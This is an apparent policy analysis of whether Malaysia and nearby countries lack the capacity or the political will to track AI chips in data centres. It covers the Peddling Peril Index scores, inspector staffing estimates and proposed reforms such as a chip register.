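The division of duties already causes confusion. Teoh reports that on 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". But police had been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to a Malaysiakini headline linked by Alhadjri and Zain. Even if the police were investigating another company, a landlord who asked the government whether there was a problem could have got different answers from the trade ministry and the police.

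Foreign sellers hold many of the missing records. According to AsiaOne, Johari said in November that anyone alleging illegal re-exports should produce the shipping manifests, because "we cannot simply accuse". That standard is fair for a prosecution, but a server builder in Taiwan has no duty to send its sales records to MITI.

Competition for skilled staff may be part of the reason, though it is poorly documented. Someone who can read a cloud company's access logs can usually earn more at that company than in government. The United States has staffing problems too. *Export Controls*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered the Commerce Department's monitoring of exported firearms. AI chips should be harder to monitor than firearms, which have serial numbers and can't be rented over the internet.

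Construction has also moved much faster than legislation. According to Teoh, data centres accounted for 0.4 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in 2021 and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. In 2021, a minister would have struggled to justify spending parliament's time on a chip register.

Slow legislation only partly excuses the delay. Malaysia's 2025 directive on AI chip exports took effect the day the government issued it, because the Strategic Trade Act already gave officials power over exports. Ministers could have started work at the same time on the missing powers over imports and customers.

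### What the Peddling Peril Index measures

An index of export control systems is the obvious place to look for a measure of capacity. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scored 200 countries and territories out of 1,300 points, using 104 indicators: 88 that add points, nine that subtract them, five for extra credit and two rounds of expert judgement.

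The researchers drew on published laws, countries' reports under Resolution 1540 and evaluations of controls on illicit finance. They also interviewed experts with knowledge of more than 60 countries, but they did not visit each country or send questionnaires.

| Country | Rank | Total (1,300) | International commitment (100) | Legislation (200) | Monitoring and detection (200) | Preventing illicit finance (400) | Enforcement (400) |
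|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | 70 | 192 | 166 | 265 | 348 |
| UAE | 36 | 898 | 59 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 43 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 |
| Saudi Arabia | 51 | 791 | 48 | 148 | 137 | 219 | 239 |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 | 59 | 180 | 153 | 152 | 233 |
| Indonesia | 90 | 600 | 57 | 93 | 135 | 149 | 166 |

The average country scored 579, so all six are above average, Malaysia by a wide margin. Malaysia's 198 points for legislation equal the United States' score and are higher than Singapore's.

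Malaysia earned those points on data from 2022 and 2023, before it had any rule on AI chips. Thailand got 180 points for legislation more than two years before it began licensing any exports under its Act. A good score therefore shows that a country has the kind of law that nuclear export control calls for, but not that anyone applies the law or that it would cover a data centre.

All six countries earned a larger share of the available points for legislation than for enforcement. The gap is widest in Thailand, which earned 90 per cent of the points for legislation and 58 per cent for enforcement. This fits Mako's view that governments have good intentions but lack the means, but it fits equally well with governments passing laws to satisfy foreign partners and then spending little on enforcing them.

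The scores for monitoring and detection are surprisingly close. Only 31 points separate Singapore from Indonesia, compared with 182 for enforcement. But the researchers had to leave out some of the most relevant indicators because governments do not usually publish the information. One was a government's knowledge of supply chains in its own country, which would include knowing who imports AI chips.

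The index also scores international commitment, but this is a limited measure of political will because it mostly counts treaties and memberships. A government can sign every weapons treaty without being interested in who rents computers in its data centres. An earlier paper, *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2022), compared groups of countries by their commitment and their need for controls. Among the six countries here, the commitment score predicts little about the total score. Malaysia has the lowest commitment score and the third-highest total, while Indonesia has a higher commitment score and the lowest total. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern.

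### Reporting and training

Reports under Resolution 1540 have similar limits. Governments tell a Security Council committee about their own laws for keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, so a country could report fully without mentioning cloud customers.

The committee has had capacity problems of its own. In 2025, delegates complained to the Security Council that a political deadlock had left the committee without a programme of work and with expert posts vacant (United Nations). Late that year, its chair told the Council that the committee had approved a voluntary reference guide on export controls (United Nations). The guide came 21 years after the resolution, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, calls it the committee's first such guide. A comprehensive review follows in 2027.

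American and European programmes have trained export control officials for many years. The main American one, Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS), helps countries write and enforce trade control laws. The White House budget office gave it the top rating, "Effective", in its 2004 assessment *Export Control Assistance*. That assessment is too old to show whether the training helps with data centres.

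*EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support*, a June 2026 grant notice from the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, offers money to reduce the risk that "weak or incomplete" export controls and investment screening will allow diversion in Malaysia, the Philippines and Cambodia. American officials thus saw a need for legal help even in a country that had scored 198 out of 200 for legislation. They were probably looking at newer risks, since the notice mentions advanced technologies and foreign investment.

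The European Union reports the results of its Partner-to-Partner (P2P) programme mainly as steps towards a control system. For Malaysia, it lists support for enforcing the law and identifying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For Thailand, it says the programme, working with the United States and Japan, raised the government's awareness of what a licensing system requires. The European Commission's expected results also include awareness and help with legislation.

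It is hard to tell whether raising awareness, which is easy, affects what happens later. Thailand eventually started licensing, but these results do not show whether the training made it start sooner. A better way to evaluate a course would be to send inspectors some falsely described servers before and after it and compare how many they found.

The European Union says Thailand has identified its traders in dual-use goods. If so, Thai officials can probably also list the companies that trade in AI servers, which would be a smaller job.

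Money for training is modest and uneven. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of American budget decisions, shows worldwide funding for EXBS rising from about $41 million to $55 million. Expertise France's *European Union "Partner-to-Partner" Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods* lists €6 million for its European project. Congress cut the American nuclear security agency's nonproliferation funds by 7.2 per cent in 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget* reports that export control work would probably suffer.

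More money for the same courses would help officers spot a mislabelled server at an airport, but it would do little to help an official find out who is using a correctly labelled one.

### Ten inspectors for 117 sites

A rough calculation shows how many inspectors Malaysia would need. Suppose three inspectors visit each of its 117 approved data-centre projects twice a year and stay for three days each time:

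*117 sites × 2 visits × 3 inspectors × 3 days = 2,106 person-days*

At 220 working days a year, that is 9.6 full-time staff. The 55 projects already operating would need only 4.5. Travel and report writing might double these figures.

Three days would be long enough for a serious count. With seven-hour days, the team would have 63 working hours. Checking 299 randomly chosen servers to look for a 1 per cent loss would take about 50 of those hours, leaving 13 to review customer contracts.

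Ten inspectors are affordable. If each cost RM150,000 a year, including overheads, they would cost RM1.5 million a year in total, less than the value of one of the servers that Malaysian customs intercepted in October 2026.

If the average site had 20 large tenants and cloud customers, and tracing the owners of each took two days a year, Malaysia would need another 21 staff. Nearly five more could handle false alarms from daily location checks on 100,000 chips, bringing the total to about 36.

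The number of customers is a guess, and a few difficult ownership chains could each take weeks to trace. Even if the work needed 100 staff, a country that approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in six months could pay for them, so money cannot be the main obstacle. Finding the right people might take a year or two, especially people who understand both company accounts and cloud software.

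Without new powers, though, the first ten inspectors could verify little. They could count the servers at 117 sites, but they would have no list to show what was missing, and operators could refuse to hand over customer contracts. The immediate bottleneck is the lack of records and of a right to demand them. Soon after the government fixed that, a shortage of staff would become the bottleneck.

### The case that will is weak

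A government can pass a law that creates a register and a right to demand contracts, so a government that has neither may simply not have wanted them enough.

Malaysia had financial reasons not to ask who its data centres' customers were. Data centres accounted for almost half of its approved investment, and industry sources told Teoh that about half of the capacity served the Chinese market. If officials had demanded customers' names, some of them might have gone to Indonesia.

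By November 2026, Malaysia also had good financial reasons to verify end use, though these do not show that it wanted to in 2025. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. The market value of YTL Power, whose group owns a data centre that press reports link to Megaspeed, fell by RM5.5 billion, or an eighth, within days. According to The News International, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce its export laws to protect RM233 billion of semiconductor trade with the United States.

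Critics can also point to Johari's statement on 12 November that "I cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought chips for its own data-centre use (AsiaOne). He was probably right about Malaysian law, but a minister who was keen to investigate could still have asked the company for its customer list, or announced that he would seek the power to demand it. He announced plans for a monitoring law the same day, but the disclosures he described did not include customers.

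A week later, Reuters reported (via AsiaOne) that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. Malaysian law had not changed in between, but Washington had announced its new rule. Pressure may have created political will that was missing before. A less damaging explanation is that the investigation covered only possible re-exports, for which Malaysia already had a law. The trade ministry's statement of 13 November supports this explanation, because it promised checks on re-exports.

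Anwar's refusal of American terms is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to AsiaOne, he told parliament on 1 December that if Chinese or other companies could not invest and produce chips in Malaysia for their own countries, "we do not agree". He was defending Chinese investment in chip production, and a country can welcome Chinese factories while still requiring a cloud company to name its customers. Good customer records would make it easier to keep Chinese investors, because Malaysia could show Washington which ones had no access to restricted chips.

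His statement shows that the two governments have different aims. Washington wants to limit China's computing power, while Malaysia mainly wants to stay out of trouble and trade with both the United States and China. Malaysia may therefore be willing to stop smuggling but much less willing to search for Chinese customers who break no Malaysian law.

Enforcing another state's rules also has political drawbacks. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, argues that Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States obliges it to mirror American restrictions on "shared threats" and risks eroding its freedom to set policy. Malaysian officials would have to enforce the restrictions and deal with angry customers, while the main security benefit would go to the United States. Mako warns that governments that comply too closely with American rules could alienate Beijing and lose Chinese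 capital. This risk is a reason for political will to be weak, although Mako says in the same essay that will is not the real constraint.

Malaysia's record is easiest to explain if the government was more willing to do some tasks than others. The export directive and the airport seizures show some determination to stop smuggling. There is much less evidence that anyone in government wanted to identify remote customers before November 2026, perhaps because no Malaysian interest was at stake.

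### Evidence that would separate will from capacity

New laws and trained staff take time, so a government's present capacity depends partly on what it wanted several years ago. A regulator's current gaps alone therefore cannot show whether the problem is a lack of political will or a lack of capacity. Officials' response when a task becomes urgent or requires fewer resources is more informative.

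| Test | If capacity is the obstacle | If will is the obstacle | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs almost nothing | Officials try it, then get stuck on harder steps | Officials do not try | No public sign that Malaysia traced Megaspeed's owners before the US listing |
| Washington supplies importers' names | Officials contact the companies | The list goes unused | Malaysia has asked for a list |
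| The government sets a budget | It creates posts but cannot fill them | It creates few posts | Staff numbers are not public |
| Foreign pressure rises, with no new resources | Little changes in practice | Practice changes quickly | Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix changed within a week |
| Ministers draft a new law | It asks for customers' names, even if few staff can check them | It leaves customers out | The plans announced in Malaysia omit customers |

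On this evidence, weak will looks more likely than Mako allows, at least on the question of who uses the chips. But the evidence is mostly about one company in one country, and officials may have taken steps they did not announce. An inexperienced ministry might also leave customers out of a draft law because it had not understood the problem, which would be a failure of expertise.

The importer list could be the best test of Johari's complaint about missing records. If the United States shares the list and Malaysian officials contact every company on it within a few months, the complaint will look sincere. If they receive the list and do nothing, a shortage of staff would be a poor excuse, because the task requires only a few dozen letters.

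An older example of pressure working dates from 2007, when, according to Albright and colleagues, the Commerce Department proposed to label some countries "destinations of diversion concern", which would have brought much closer scrutiny of exports to them. The targets were trading hubs used by the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology. The department never finalised the rule, because the targeted countries created strategic trade control systems.

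This suggests that those governments could have acted earlier but lacked a reason to. However, a government under threat can pass a law much faster than it can build a staff able to apply it. Thailand passed its Act in 2019 and issued no licences under it until 2026.

The criteria that Albright and colleagues adapt from that proposal refer to "inability or unwillingness" to control diversion, as if either were enough. The US government may reasonably treat the two alike when it decides whether to allow a shipment. It should distinguish them when it decides how to improve controls, because training will not help an official whose minister does not want to know about diversion, and an honest official who lacks records will still lack them after a threat.

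### Assessing the proposed reforms

A chip register would do most to make the other reforms useful. Operators already need inventories to run their businesses, so their main extra work would be reporting deliveries and removals by serial number. They would object more strongly to naming customers. A government could require this only for customers with, say, 300 or more high-end chips. That threshold is well below the American one and would exempt most small businesses.

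The News International suggests that Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry once it had a list of buyers. Publishing the whole registry would be a mistake, because it would show thieves where the servers were and competitors how fast a company was growing. Totals by state or by operator would still let journalists and researchers notice figures that made no sense.

The register would also need a source of information other than the operators, and an arrangement like the one between Germany and the UAE could supply it. According to Albright and colleagues, when a German exporter applies to sell nuclear-related goods to a buyer in the UAE, Germany's licensing agency shares the buyer's end-use declaration with its Emirati counterpart, which reviews it. Malaysia and the United States could do the same for AI chips. BIS would send MITI the declaration from each application for the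 new country licence, and MITI would check the buyer before BIS decided.

MITI would then learn the buyer's name before the chips arrived. It would still miss chips already in Malaysia and those going to American companies, which don't need the country licence. BIS could help with the American companies by sharing the monthly reports they file. The checks would have to be quick, or exporters would blame Malaysia as well as Washington for delays.

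A single lead agency would give operators and foreign governments one office to deal with. In Malaysia the obvious choice is the Strategic Trade Secretariat, which has experience with export control. But it is part of the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, which also promotes investment, so its inspectors might have to report problems with a project that their own minister had just welcomed. Thailand would have the same problem if it chose the Board of Investment. Customs would be more independent, but its officers know more about physical shipments than about cloud accounts.

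A government could name one office to keep the register and give it a legal right to data from customs, the company registry and the investment authority. The other agencies could keep their present roles, so there would be no need to move everyone into a new agency, which could take years. Requiring the office to report to parliament each year on how many sites it had visited and how many chips it could not find would make the results harder for ministers to ignore.

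Shared regional inspectors make more sense for countries that need only a few. On the same schedule of visits, the 42 data-centre projects Thailand approved between 2024 and 2026 would need only 3.4 full-time inspectors. A team that small might not include anyone who could read both a Hong Kong company's accounts and a cloud provider's logs. Malaysia would need more inspectors and could employ its own specialists, but it might still share a few with its neighbours for difficult cases.

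Countries could share inspectors' skills more easily than their legal powers. A Singaporean specialist has no right to enter a data centre in Johor, and Indonesia does not have a comprehensive law for a regional team to enforce. Specialists could accompany local officers as advisers, much as BIS agents accompanied Singaporean officers to Megaspeed's premises. Governments would need rules on what information an adviser could take home, since a customer list from Johor would interest data-centre companies in Singapore.

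Mako favours regional coordination because it would make it harder for outside powers to play governments off against each other. Coordination would also reduce governments' fear of losing customers to a neighbour that asks fewer questions. If Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all demanded customer names from the same date, a customer that wanted to hide its identity would gain nothing by moving from Johor to Batam. But each government would be tempted to delay while the others went first.

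Fees on operators could pay for the staff. Suppose Malaysia spent RM300,000 a year, twice the earlier figure, on each of 36 specialists to compete with data centres for staff. The total would be RM10.8 million, or about RM92,000 for each approved project. That would be about RM7,700 for each of the 1,400 megawatts of capacity Malaysia had in November 2026. A tenant with an 18-megawatt lease would pay around RM139,000 a year, less than a tenth of the price of one AI server.

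A regulator funded by fees may become reluctant to shut down the companies that pay them. Parliament could reduce that risk by sending the money to the treasury and setting the regulator's budget separately. The fee should also be based on electrical capacity, because a fee per chip would reward operators for leaving chips off the register.
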